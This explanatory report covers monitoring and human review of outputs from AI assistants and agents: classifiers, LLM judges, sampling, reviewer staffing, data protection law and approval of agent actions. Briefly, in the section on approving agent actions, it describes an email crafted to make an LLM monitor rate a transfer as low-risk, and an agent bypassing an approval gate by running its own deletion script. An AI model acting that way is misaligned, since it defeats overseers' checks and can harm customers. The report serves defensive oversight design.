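Choi and colleagues tested classifiers on replies about finance, medicine and law. They reported F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful replies that the classifier catches. On medical replies, OpenAI's general moderation service scored 2 out of 100 and Microsoft's scored 5. These services screen for content such as hate and violence, which a dangerous instruction about intravenous feeding does not contain. ExpGuard, which the team trained on these three subjects, scored 86. At its normal setting, it still missed 20% of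 the harmful medical replies and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the harmless ones. Experts checked only the financial labels in the test; a vote among three language models decided the medical and legal ones.

These results fall far short of what some practitioners aim for. *Harmful / Toxic Content Generation*, a page in an online knowledge base on AI risk, sets a target of missing fewer than 0.1% of the harmful prompts in a test. To show that a classifier had met this target, a tester would need to run about 3,000 harmful prompts without a single miss.

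A classifier's measured accuracy also varies widely from one test to another. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the rest. In Choi and colleagues' test, it caught only 24% of harmful medical prompts. The most likely explanation is that Choi and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts whose danger only a specialist would notice. The insurer can't tell from either figure how well ShieldGemma would work on its own members' conversations, so it has to label a few hundred of its own replies and test ShieldGemma on them.

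It should do this separately for each language its members use. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran safety classifiers on prompts that asked for misinformation, all of which they should have flagged. One version of Meta's Llama Guard flagged fewer than 10% of the Igbo prompts, while the rates in other languages often exceeded 30 to 50%.

The bigger problem for an insurer is that these classifiers detect content that is harmful in itself, and the reply about the knee replacement contains none. A classifier trained on the insurer's own examples could recognise the promise of cover in that reply, but showing that the promise is false requires checking it against the member's plan.

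Classifiers are also bad at showing a reviewer where the problem is. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 classifiers. The best reached an F1 of 86 out of 100 at judging whether a final reply was safe, but only 14 at picking out the words that made it unsafe. A reviewer will therefore generally have to read the whole of a flagged reply.

### A second language model as judge

A company can also have a second language model grade each reply using written instructions. Such a judge can apply a rule without training examples and compare the reply with the text of the plan. It costs more per reply than a classifier, and its strictness varies a great deal from model to model.

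Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, had two models look for medical answers that were more definite than the evidence allowed. In a set chosen to contain more unsafe answers than usual, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, caught all six that most of the physicians on a panel considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe answers it graded from this set, but it graded only one unsafe answer, so its miss rate is unknown. The two judges agreed on 67% of 3,534 answers. Where they disagreed, GPT-5.4-nano was nearly always stricter, and two physicians sided with Claude in all 46 of the disputed cases they could assess.

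Other AI judges are too lenient. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini put 61 of 88 conversations in the top class for safety and accuracy, while human annotators put 42 there after settling their disagreements. An insurer that used this judge to decide which replies to release would let through many that a trained person would have stopped.

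Middle grades are the hardest to apply. *TAF-MED* (2026) compared how GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and two physicians graded 1,200 replies to people who meant to treat themselves. The model matched the physicians' agreed grade 94.3% of the time, but its F1 score for the middle grade was only 58 out of 100, compared with more than 94 for both "safe" and "unsafe". Of the physicians' own 94 disagreements, 69 involved the middle grade. The insurer's scheme has two middle grades, hold and flag, so the insurer should expect many arguable decisions there. That is a good reason to separate the two by a price or a type of action rather than by a judge's impression of how serious a reply is.

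Narrow questions help a model detect outputs that need review. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for small, well-defined jobs, such as deciding whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. When a clinician checked the results, at least 95% of GPT-5.1's positive answers were right, and it had found at least 96% of the cases. The insurer would probably do better to ask "Does this reply tell the member to wait before seeking care?" than "Is this reply safe?"

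It should also choose a judge from a different developer than the assistant's. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges favoured their own output, longer answers and answers in a certain position. A later experiment with detailed grading instructions found no preference for length, so careful instructions may remove some of these biases.

### The model's own confidence

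The cheapest way to detect outputs that need review is to ask the assistant how likely its answer is to be right and flag any answer that falls below a set threshold. AIUC-1 lists flagging low-confidence responses as an example of a core control under D001, its requirement on invented facts.

The method works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 1,373 medical examination questions. The model answered 82.7% of them correctly. It gave a probability of at least 0.9 for 93.2% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 errors. An insurer that flagged every answer below 0.9 would have flagged 93 answers and caught 57 errors, but about three-quarters of the errors would have gone out without review.

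A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are right. GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average. Only 41% of the answers to which it assigned a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 were right.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make for better flags. The same test included Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and can't write text. Its probabilities were off by only 6 points on average. Yet for both Jev and GPT-6 Sol, about 94% of answers were right in the half where the model was most confident. Flagging depends on whether a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. GPT-6 Sol did fairly well on this measure. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it was more confident in the right one about 80% of the time. But to catch roughly 82% of its errors, the insurer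 would have had to flag 47% of its answers.

Confidence also doesn't measure the harm a mistake would do. A model may be unsure of a clinic's opening hours and certain about a dose. The insurer can reasonably use low confidence to move a reply to a stricter grade, but it shouldn't use high confidence to release a reply that its other rules would hold. Another reason for caution is that GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the correct choice.

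### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose that 200 of the insurer's 100,000 daily replies, or 0.2%, are high-risk under its written rules. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 180 high-risk replies and 1,996 others, for a total of 2,176. Only 8.3% of those flags are correct, and the detector misses 20 high-risk replies.

If *p* is the share of replies that are high-risk (the base rate), *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then:

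share of flags that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, the result depends mainly on *p* and the ratio of *d* to *f*. The insurer has 499 ordinary replies for every high-risk one, and its detector is 45 times as likely to flag a high-risk reply as an ordinary one. For half the flags to be right, it would have to be 499 times as likely. A detector that still caught 90% of high-risk replies could then wrongly flag at most 0.18% of ordinary ones.

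Published scores don't show this because test sets contain far more harmful material than real traffic does. In Wu and colleagues' test, 45% of the final replies were unsafe. At that rate, 97% of the insurer's flags would be right, and its detector would have an F1 of 94 out of 100, compared with 15 on the insurer's own traffic.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check whether the references in a scientific paper are real. If 2% of references are false, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are real. Even the best tool raised four or five false alarms for every false reference it caught. The comparison between tools still holds when the base rate changes, so the insurer can use a benchmark to choose a detector, but not to predict how many of its flags will be right.

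If the insurer used the strict judge from Afrasyab's experiment, which wrongly flagged 45% of ordinary replies, it would get about 45,000 false alarms a day.

One way to get fewer false alarms is to check fewer replies. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation, recommends limiting checks to high-value decision points, where the base rate is higher. Suppose that 10,000 of the insurer's replies concern symptoms, medicines, expensive treatment or cancellations, and that these include 180 of the 200 high-risk ones. If the detector runs only on them, it raises 358 flags, of which 162 (45%) are right. The insurer now misses 38 high-risk replies a day instead of 20, but it has got rid of five-sixths of the workload. (The real gain would be somewhat smaller. With the easy replies gone, the detector would probably go wrong on more than 2% of the ordinary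 ones that remain.)

### Moving the threshold

A company can catch more high-risk replies by lowering its classifier's threshold, but it will also get more false alarms. Choi and colleagues measured ExpGuard at several settings on medical replies. The table applies those rates to the insurer's 100,000 replies, and the last row shows the invented detector for comparison.

| Detector and setting | High-risk replies caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
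|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard, 1% of harmless replies flagged | 85 | 115 | 998 | 7.9% |
| ExpGuard, 5% flagged | 150 | 50 | 4,990 | 2.9% |
| ExpGuard, normal setting (6.4% flagged) | 160 | 40 | 6,387 | 2.4% |
| Invented detector, 2% flagged | 180 | 20 | 1,996 | 8.3% |

Moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting adds about 60 false alarms for each additional high-risk reply caught. Moving from the 5% setting to the normal setting adds about 140 for each. Reading 60 false alarms is worthwhile to catch a reply that tells someone to ignore chest pain, but hard to justify for a reply about a $300 bill. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category of harm.

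These figures may overstate false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that testers often choose difficult harmless cases, but much of the insurer's traffic is about forms and passwords. Even so, the invented detector is clearly better than a classifier specialists built for the purpose.

Combining detectors can catch more high-risk replies without adding many flags. Suppose the insurer runs ExpGuard at the 5% setting and has a judge answer narrow questions about each of the 5,140 flagged replies. If the judge clears 80% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the high-risk replies, about 1,140 flags remain. That is nearly the same number as at the 1% setting, but they include 142 high-risk replies instead of 85. The gain would shrink if the judge tended to make mistakes on the same replies as the classifier.

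The threshold also determines what happens to borderline replies. The sample code in *Harmful / Toxic Content Generation* blocks a reply whose score reaches the threshold and sends it to a person if the score is below the threshold but at least 80% of it. For self-harm, the threshold is 0.4 for adults and 0.2 for minors, which is a simple way to allow for the user's vulnerability. The code sets the child safety threshold at zero to express zero tolerance, but no score is below zero, so the code as written would block every reply. A team would notice this mistake within minutes, but it could easily overlook a threshold that was too high, because the only sign would be a short review queue.

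### Sampling the unflagged replies

Nobody normally reviews unflagged replies, so the 20 that the detector misses each day don't appear in any report. Complaints reveal only some of them, since a member who gets a wrong answer often doesn't know it is wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. These estimates correlate only weakly with user reports.

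The insurer therefore has to check some of its 97,824 unflagged replies. Suppose it picks 1,000 at random and finds none that is high-risk. If 0.3% of all unflagged replies were high-risk, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. (When a sample contains no high-risk replies, this limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.) At that rate, the insurer could be missing up to about 293 high-risk replies a day.

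That is more than the 200 high-risk replies the assistant produces. Even if the detector caught none of them, the sample would contain no high-risk replies about one day in eight. If it caught half, that would happen on more than a third of days. An insurer that reports finding no problems in 1,000 unflagged replies has therefore given its auditor little evidence that the detector works.

The sample also has to be random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the checked outputs show on their own from what random selection adds. Without random selection, 1,000 clean replies prove only that those 1,000 were clean. The insurer can extend the result to the other 96,824 only because every reply had the same chance of being selected. If a supervisor picks replies that look interesting, or takes the first 1,000 of the morning, the 0.3% figure no longer applies.

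Checking for longer makes the estimate more precise. If the insurer checks 1,000 replies a day for 30 days, it can expect to find about six high-risk ones. Finding six in 30,000 would suggest that the detector misses about 20 a day, with a 95% range from roughly 7 to 43. That is precise enough to be useful, provided that neither the assistant nor the detector changes during the month.

Targeted sampling finds more misses with the same number of checks. The insurer divides the unflagged replies by risk score and checks a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged replies contain 15 of the 20 misses and the other 92,824 contain five. If reviewers check 800 from the top group and 200 from the rest, they will find about 2.4 misses a day on average, against 0.2 with a plain random sample. To estimate the total, the insurer counts each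 miss found in the top group as about six (5,000 divided by 800) and each one found in the rest as about 464 (92,824 divided by 200). Without these weights, it would greatly overestimate its misses.

The scores don't have to be well calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes that a model's stated confidence can be useful for dividing up a sample as long as the groups differ in how often the model is wrong. GPT-6 Sol's confidence would meet this condition on the examination questions, where 61% of the answers it gave with confidence below 0.9 were wrong, compared with 14% of the others. Reviewers could therefore use its confidence to choose where to sample, even though it is a poor way to decide which outputs to flag.

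With targeting, the insurer learns less about replies with low scores. Even if 200 sampled replies from the lower group are all clean, that group could still contain nearly 1,400 misses. Over 30 days the figure falls to about 46 a day. These would also be the most worrying misses, because they would come from kinds of reply that the detector doesn't recognise at all. Pinterest's system adds a small fixed amount to every risk score before it draws the sample, so that even items with very low scores can be selected. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the items into groups, which protects against unreliable scores, and then favours the riskier items within each group.

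These calculations assume that the checkers make no mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports that people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. If the insurer's checkers overlook half of the high-risk replies, finding none in a sample of 1,000 rules out only rates above 0.6%.

False alarms by the checker distort the estimate even more. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest, about half of its finds are false. Among the insurer's unflagged replies, only about 0.02% are high-risk, so the same model would produce five false finds for every true one. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

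true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *f* is the labeller's false-alarm rate and *r* is the share of real cases it finds. The correction works only if the company knows *f* very accurately. If the insurer believed *f* was 0.08% when it was really 0.1%, it would estimate about twice as many misses as there were. With so few flagged outputs, it is easier to have a specialist reread each one before counting it.

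## Running the human review

The detector in the insurer example sends 2,176 replies a day to human reviewers. C007.3 lists the parts of a review workflow, from assigning reviewers to checking that the process works, but sets no numbers for them. An insurer that copied the list into a procedure would still have to decide how many people to hire, which replies to hold back and what reviewers may do when they find a mistake.

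### Assigning reviewers

If a review takes three minutes on average, the day's flags take 108.8 hours to review. Someone on an eight-hour shift can manage perhaps six hours of careful reading, so the insurer needs 19 reviewers on duty each day. Because the assistant answers members seven days a week, the insurer needs to employ about 27 people on five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

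Even 19 reviewers are barely enough. They can clear 2,280 flags a day, so a day with 10% more flags than usual leaves more than a hundred for the next morning. With 15 reviewers, the insurer clears 1,800 a day and the backlog grows by 376 a day. After a week the backlog reaches 2,632, and a new item waits about a day and a half. After a month the wait is more than six days, and it keeps growing unless the staffing or the number of flags changes.

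The insurer could hire four more people or flag fewer replies. Running the detector only on the riskiest subjects would leave 358 flags, which three reviewers can just about clear, but would miss 18 more high-risk replies a day. Either choice is defensible, but somebody senior should make it and write down why.

The third possibility is that reviewers read faster, which they can do without anyone's approval. Seven people could clear the queue at about 70 seconds per flagged item. An auditor can spot this by dividing the hours on the rota by the number of flagged items closed. The ICO's *Human review*, a set of audit criteria from the UK's data protection regulator, calls for a manageable caseload and enough staff to give each task appropriate time.

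The insurer must also choose between one pool of reviewers and several specialist queues. A single pool copes better with absences and uneven demand. Specialists make better judgements because a claims handler knows what prior authorisation means and a nurse can tell when advice about a medicine is dangerous. But a queue that depends on one nurse stops when that nurse is away. A reasonable compromise is a general pool that passes medical replies to a small group of nurses, with at least two on every shift. If the insurer hires an outside firm instead, the ICO expects the insurer to check that the firm carries out the reviews as directed and at the right stage. This check matters more if the firm is paid per item.

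In some products the user can be the reviewer. FINOS's *Human-in-the-loop output review*, an entry in a catalogue of controls for the finance industry, describes applications that let users approve or change an agent's output before anyone shares it or acts on it. This suits a claims handler who drafts letters with an assistant, but it would do little for the insurer's members, who ask about their cover because they don't know the answer.

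Reviewers need some independence from the people whose product they are checking. The ICO wants reviewers to be able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines and job descriptions that reflect this. A reviewer who reports to the manager responsible for the assistant's response times has a reason to approve its outputs. BCG, a consultancy, describes how reviews become cursory without any bad intent. Proper evaluation takes longer than the system's designers assumed when they set efficiency targets, but managers still have to meet those targets, so staff give outputs only a quick look. The ICO has also said reviewers must feel confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

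### Holding replies and setting response times

Holding a reply prevents harm if the reply is wrong but delays the member if it is right. If the insurer held every flagged reply, it would delay about 11 ordinary replies for every high-risk one. It therefore makes sense to hold a reply only when a mistake would do much more harm than the delay.

For a reply that has already gone out, the response time determines how long a member may rely on a wrong answer. Someone with the wrong number of physiotherapy sessions is unlikely to use them all by Thursday, so two days is soon enough. The insurer might set these targets:

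| Reply or action | Reviewer | Target | If nobody responds in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held: cover for a knee replacement | Claims specialist | Four working hours | A second specialist gets it, and the reply stays on hold |
| Held: cancelling a policy from midnight | Member services | 8 p.m. the same day | The policy stays in force, and a supervisor can backdate the cancellation |
| Flagged: conflicting limits on physiotherapy | Benefits reviewer | Two working days | The item stays open and goes on the supervisor's overdue list |

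The last column is easy to forget. If held replies went out automatically when their time expired, a staff shortage would mean they all went out unreviewed. The default should be the action whose mistakes are easier to undo. An extra day's premium is easy to refund, while a member who falls ill on the first day without insurance may have no remedy. Holding a reply by default also makes the member wait, so the member should get a message saying that a person is checking the answer and when to expect it.

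Priorities matter most when the insurer is short of staff. Suppose 400 of the daily flags are holds and the 15 reviewers take those first. Members with held replies get their answers on time, but the backlog consists entirely of replies that other members have already received. After a week, a newly flagged reply that has already been sent waits nearly two days for review, and the next day the wait exceeds the target. The average response time for all items could hide this for a while, whereas the age of the oldest open item in each grade is harder to misread.

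### What reviewers see and what they can do

To judge the held reply that says the plan covers a knee replacement in full without prior authorisation, the reviewer needs the member's question and the earlier conversation, the exact reply, the clauses the assistant relied on, the member's plan and the rule that caused the hold. The reply sounds plausible, and without the plan the reviewer can't check whether it is correct.

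AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review is a formality if reviewers see only a proposed action, without its reasons, data sources and likely consequences. It also warns against giving them raw logs. It recommends storing the full material, putting the main factors at the top and letting reviewers open the rest from the screen where they decide. For the knee replacement, the top of the screen might show the sentence about prior authorisation next to the clause that governs it.

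AWS also suggests showing reviewers explanations, confidence scores and similar cases. Similar cases could be very useful if a person decided them. Confidence scores are more doubtful, since a wrong answer can still get a high score, and a reviewer who sees "96% confident" may check less carefully.

Sometimes the deciding fact isn't in the system. For example, the member may have a letter in which the insurer already authorised the operation. The Dutch data protection regulator's 2025 guidance on automated decisions about people requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Reviewers therefore need a way to ask the member questions, and the three-minute average has to allow for the cases in which they do.

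Reviewers also need enough power to deal with what they find:

- Reject: the reply never goes out, and a person answers instead.
- Correct: the reviewer changes the sentence about prior authorisation and sends the rest.
- Recall: if the reply has already gone out, the reviewer contacts the member and reverses any action that followed from it.
- Stop: the reviewer switches off replies on one subject, or the whole assistant, until somebody has fixed the cause.

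Stopping the system is the power companies are most likely to reserve for managers. But if a reviewer notices at 9 a.m. that the assistant is using last year's price list, correcting flagged replies one at a time leaves the unflagged ones wrong all day. The insurer could let any reviewer pause the assistant's replies on one subject for an hour, while only a supervisor could extend the pause or shut down the assistant. The insurer would then need another way to answer members. The ICO suggests a fallback option, such as moving to manual work, with an agreed period for developers to fix the fault.

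A serious mistake should also trigger the company's incident plan. For harmful outputs that cause customers significant harm, E002 of AIUC-1 has companies assign staff to immediate steps such as freezing the system, suppressing outputs and notifying customers. Reviewers will often be the first to know of such a mistake, so the review procedure should specify whom they call.

### Escalating cases and recording decisions

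A reviewer should escalate a case when the sources conflict, when it needs expertise the reviewer lacks, or when the same fault may affect other people. The physiotherapy question meets the first condition because two plan documents give different limits. A benefits specialist can decide which document applies, and whoever maintains the documents then has to correct the other one, or the same conflict will be flagged again.

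Many companies make it harder to challenge an output than to accept it. BCG describes reviewers who assume that the system is right and must complete tedious administrative steps to justify disagreeing with it. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a form with six boxes, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. The insurer could ask for a one-line reason in both cases. At ten seconds each, that adds about six hours a day across 2,176 flags, and the insurer needs a twentieth reviewer. That is a real cost, but without written reasons it is hard to tell whether reviewers read the outputs they approved.

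The ICO's audit criteria include a log of overrides with the reasons for them, and a record of what reviewers considered in reaching their decisions. AWS lists the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation under review, the decision and any escalation. Put together, the record for the knee replacement could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Reference number and exact text of the held reply |
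| Reason for the flag | Statement about cover for a treatment above $5,000 |
| Times | Flagged 10:42, opened 13:05, decided 13:11 |
| Reviewer | Staff number and role (claims specialist) |
| Evidence consulted | Prior authorisation clause, 2026 edition of the plan |
| Decision | Corrected |
| Reason | The plan covers the operation but requires prior authorisation |
| What the member received | Corrected text, sent 13:12 |
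| Escalation and follow-up | Faulty plan summary sent to the benefits team |

The record keeps both versions of the reply, because the corrected one alone wouldn't show what the assistant got wrong. It also lists separately when the reviewer opened the item and when they made the decision. Here the member waited almost two and a half hours, and the review took six minutes. If the record had only the first and last times, nobody could tell a careful review from an item that sat in the queue until someone clicked "approve".

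These records contain most of what the insurer needs for its regular workflow check. Every month, a supervisor can look at overdue items, minutes per review, unresolved escalations and how often each reviewer changes a reply. AWS recommends looking for signs of fatigue and adjusting approval thresholds accordingly.

The ICO also expects a way to re-review and overturn decisions, for instance because of "one rogue human reviewer". If most reviewers change about ten replies a day and one changes none for a week, a colleague should reread that person's work. A week's work is 600 items, or 30 hours of reading, so starting with a sample is sensible.

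### When a review counts in data protection law

Data protection law has the most developed account of when human review is more than a formality, because a company's duties can depend on whether it is. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them credit. It allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Since 5 February 2026, the UK has generally allowed them if the company provides safeguards, with tighter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

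LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review plays two roles under these rules. Review before a decision, which the ICO calls "human involvement", can mean that the decision isn't solely automated, so the special rules don't apply. Review afterwards, which the ICO calls "human intervention", is a safeguard that the company owes people when the rules do apply.

For involvement to be meaningful, according to the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person should:

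- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks don't suffice, because they will leave some decisions unchecked. Human involvement in designing the system doesn't help either, because it happens long before the decision.

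This creates a problem for any company that relies on flagging. If the employer whose software rejects 350 of 400 applicants operates in the UK, and a recruiter carefully reviews the 20 rejections the software flags as doubtful, the other 330 are still solely automated decisions. A company could run an exemplary C007 workflow and still owe the legal safeguards to nearly everyone it rejected. Reviewing decisions after their release doesn't help either, because human involvement has to come before the company applies the decision.

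Sending every rejection to a recruiter isn't enough if the recruiter only clicks to confirm it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that automated recruitment tools were doing more than supporting decisions, although most employers using them believed otherwise because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores but in practice concentrated on the green candidates and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to make each one.

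So the same manager can, in one afternoon, give meaningful review to the successful candidates and none to the others. Average review time would hide this difference. If the recruiter with 400 applications spends ten minutes on each of the 50 that the software recommends and ten seconds on each of the 350 that it rejects, the average is 84 seconds, which looks adequate.

In the ICO's example of an adequate human review, a recruiter goes through every candidate's scores, profile and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides each case. This is slow, and employers buy automated recruitment tools to save time. Under the ICO's approach, they can either review every candidate properly or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards.

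The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives the company a month to act on a request, or up to three for complex or repeated ones. The reviewer needs access to all the relevant data the system used and must consider any new evidence from the person. An employer that chooses this route may need fewer reviewers, because only some applicants will ask for a review. But the software may also have misread the CVs of applicants who don't ask because they don't suspect a mistake.

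In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that uses it "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo reports. A company that sells scores may therefore be subject to the rules on automated decisions even if a person at the bank makes the final decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, in part because its software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the EU's board of data protection regulators (EDPB), notes that Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair said a person should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

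The British criteria may still change, but their direction is fairly clear. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. In September, a UK parliamentary committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a person was not enough, and that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form their own view. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds a condition from engineering, that reviewers must have the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

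Most of the insurer's flagged replies only describe a plan, so they probably wouldn't count as decisions about a person under these rules, though refusing a claim would be different. The ICO's criteria are still a good test for the flagged replies, and are stricter than anything in C007.3. With 15 reviewers and a growing backlog, the insurer would soon fail the timing criterion.

### Approving what agents do

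Reviewing an agent's payments, deletions and messages to outsiders after they happen may be too late. A company that wants to approve actions beforehand needs a reliable way to decide which ones require approval.

AWS advises against leaving that decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent. An email the agent is processing could contain text designed to make the model rate a bank transfer as low-risk. Fixed rules based on the type of action and its target are much harder to manipulate. AWS's baseline lets agents read data freely, but requires one person's approval for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and external communications.

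The approver has to see the details that matter for each action. For a payment, these are the payee, amount and account; for a deletion, the number of records and the state of the backup; and for a message, the recipients and full text. The approval should cover only those details, so if the agent changes the account number afterwards, it should have to request approval again.

For a long task, the company can have someone approve the whole plan or each step. Suppose the insurer charged some members twice in March and asks an agent to refund them. The agent proposes to find the double payments, calculate the refunds, pay them and email the members. A supervisor approves the plan because nothing is wrong with it. The agent then finds 4,100 double payments, but 900 of them come from members who also pay for a spouse's separate policy.

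The supervisor couldn't have found that mistake in the plan, because the list didn't exist yet. Approving each refund might catch it, but at three minutes each that would take 205 hours. It would be better for the supervisor to check perhaps 50 cases and give a second approval once the agent has the list and before it pays anyone. More than a fifth of the payments on the list are legitimate, so a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include some. In general, approving a plan works if the agent has to stop again before the first step it can't undo, and whenever it departs from the plan.

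Spending limits are an alternative to human approval for small, frequent payments. Suppose an agent issues 400 refunds a day, averaging $12. Approving them all would occupy four reviewers to protect $4,800 a day. A limit of $50 a refund and $6,000 a day costs almost nothing to run and caps the daily loss even when no one is watching. The agent also needs a limit per member, or it could split a $200 refund into four $50 refunds. Limits are much less useful for deletions and messages, because a single message can disclose a member's diagnosis to the wrong person.

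The body that sets security standards for card payments accepts either human approval of each task or monitoring of agents as they carry out authorised actions, according to advisory guidance that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*. A company that chooses monitoring should define which actions are permitted, which still need approval, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse changes. For agents with access to unencrypted card data, the guidance calls for explicit human approval of any action involving that data.

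Software can enforce some of this. On 15 May 2026, UiPath, which makes tools for automating office work, introduced an optional policy for agents built in its Studio Web editor. When administrators switch it on, nobody can create or publish an agent without a defined point for human validation or approval, according to UiPath's *May 2026* release notes. The policy applies only when people design and publish the agent, so a company using the agent still has to check that the approval point comes before the risky step and that somebody competent answers the requests.

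AWS documents a way to require human approval while an agent is running. Its Step Functions service, which runs multi-step processes, pauses before the sensitive action and issues a token. An approval application shows the request to a reviewer and returns the token with a yes or a no. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the process can alert a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. The pause is built into the process, so it occurs even if the agent doesn't request approval.

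AWS's Bedrock Agents service has a simpler option for cases where the user is also the approver. The agent pauses and sends the name and details of the proposed action to the company's application, which asks the user to confirm. The protection depends on how the company writes that application. If a developer sets it to approve actions automatically during testing and forgets to change it back, the agent will still pause, but its actions will be approved without the user being asked.

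Code that an agent writes needs separate treatment, because the agent may run it immediately. Suppose the insurer requires approval whenever an agent calls its "delete record" function. An agent with a database password could write and run a short script that deletes the records directly, without triggering an approval request. A reviewer who read the script an hour later would be too late to prevent the deletion. The insurer should therefore restrict both the functions the agent can call and what its password allows it to do.

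AIUC-1 covers part of this problem. B006 has a core control that limits agents to approved services. Its supplemental examples include a sandbox (a closed environment with restricted access to files, networks and passwords) and a check that compares each action with the company's policy before it runs. B010 promotes secure patterns in generated code, such as safe database queries, but a securely written script can still delete the wrong records. In a sandbox without real data or passwords, the agent can run and correct its code repeatedly. A person then reviews the finished version before it reaches the live system, while rejecting it can still prevent harm.

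## Measuring whether reviewers catch the errors

The insurer's records show who reviewed a reply, when, and what they decided, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake. C007.3 suggests regularly checking that the workflow is effective. The main measure in such a check is the reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of wrong high-risk replies reaching them that they recognise as wrong.

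In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that relied on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they depend on it. Walter (2023), in a brief on the EU AI Act for the German economic research institute ZEW, likewise argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm. Researchers have since run many such tests, several with language models.

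### Experiments in which people missed errors

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

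About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a bad recommendation was probably larger. The trial shows that the training wasn't enough, but without an untrained group for comparison, it can't show whether the training helped.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its sources, and then keep or change their own. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the AI. But when a physician had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

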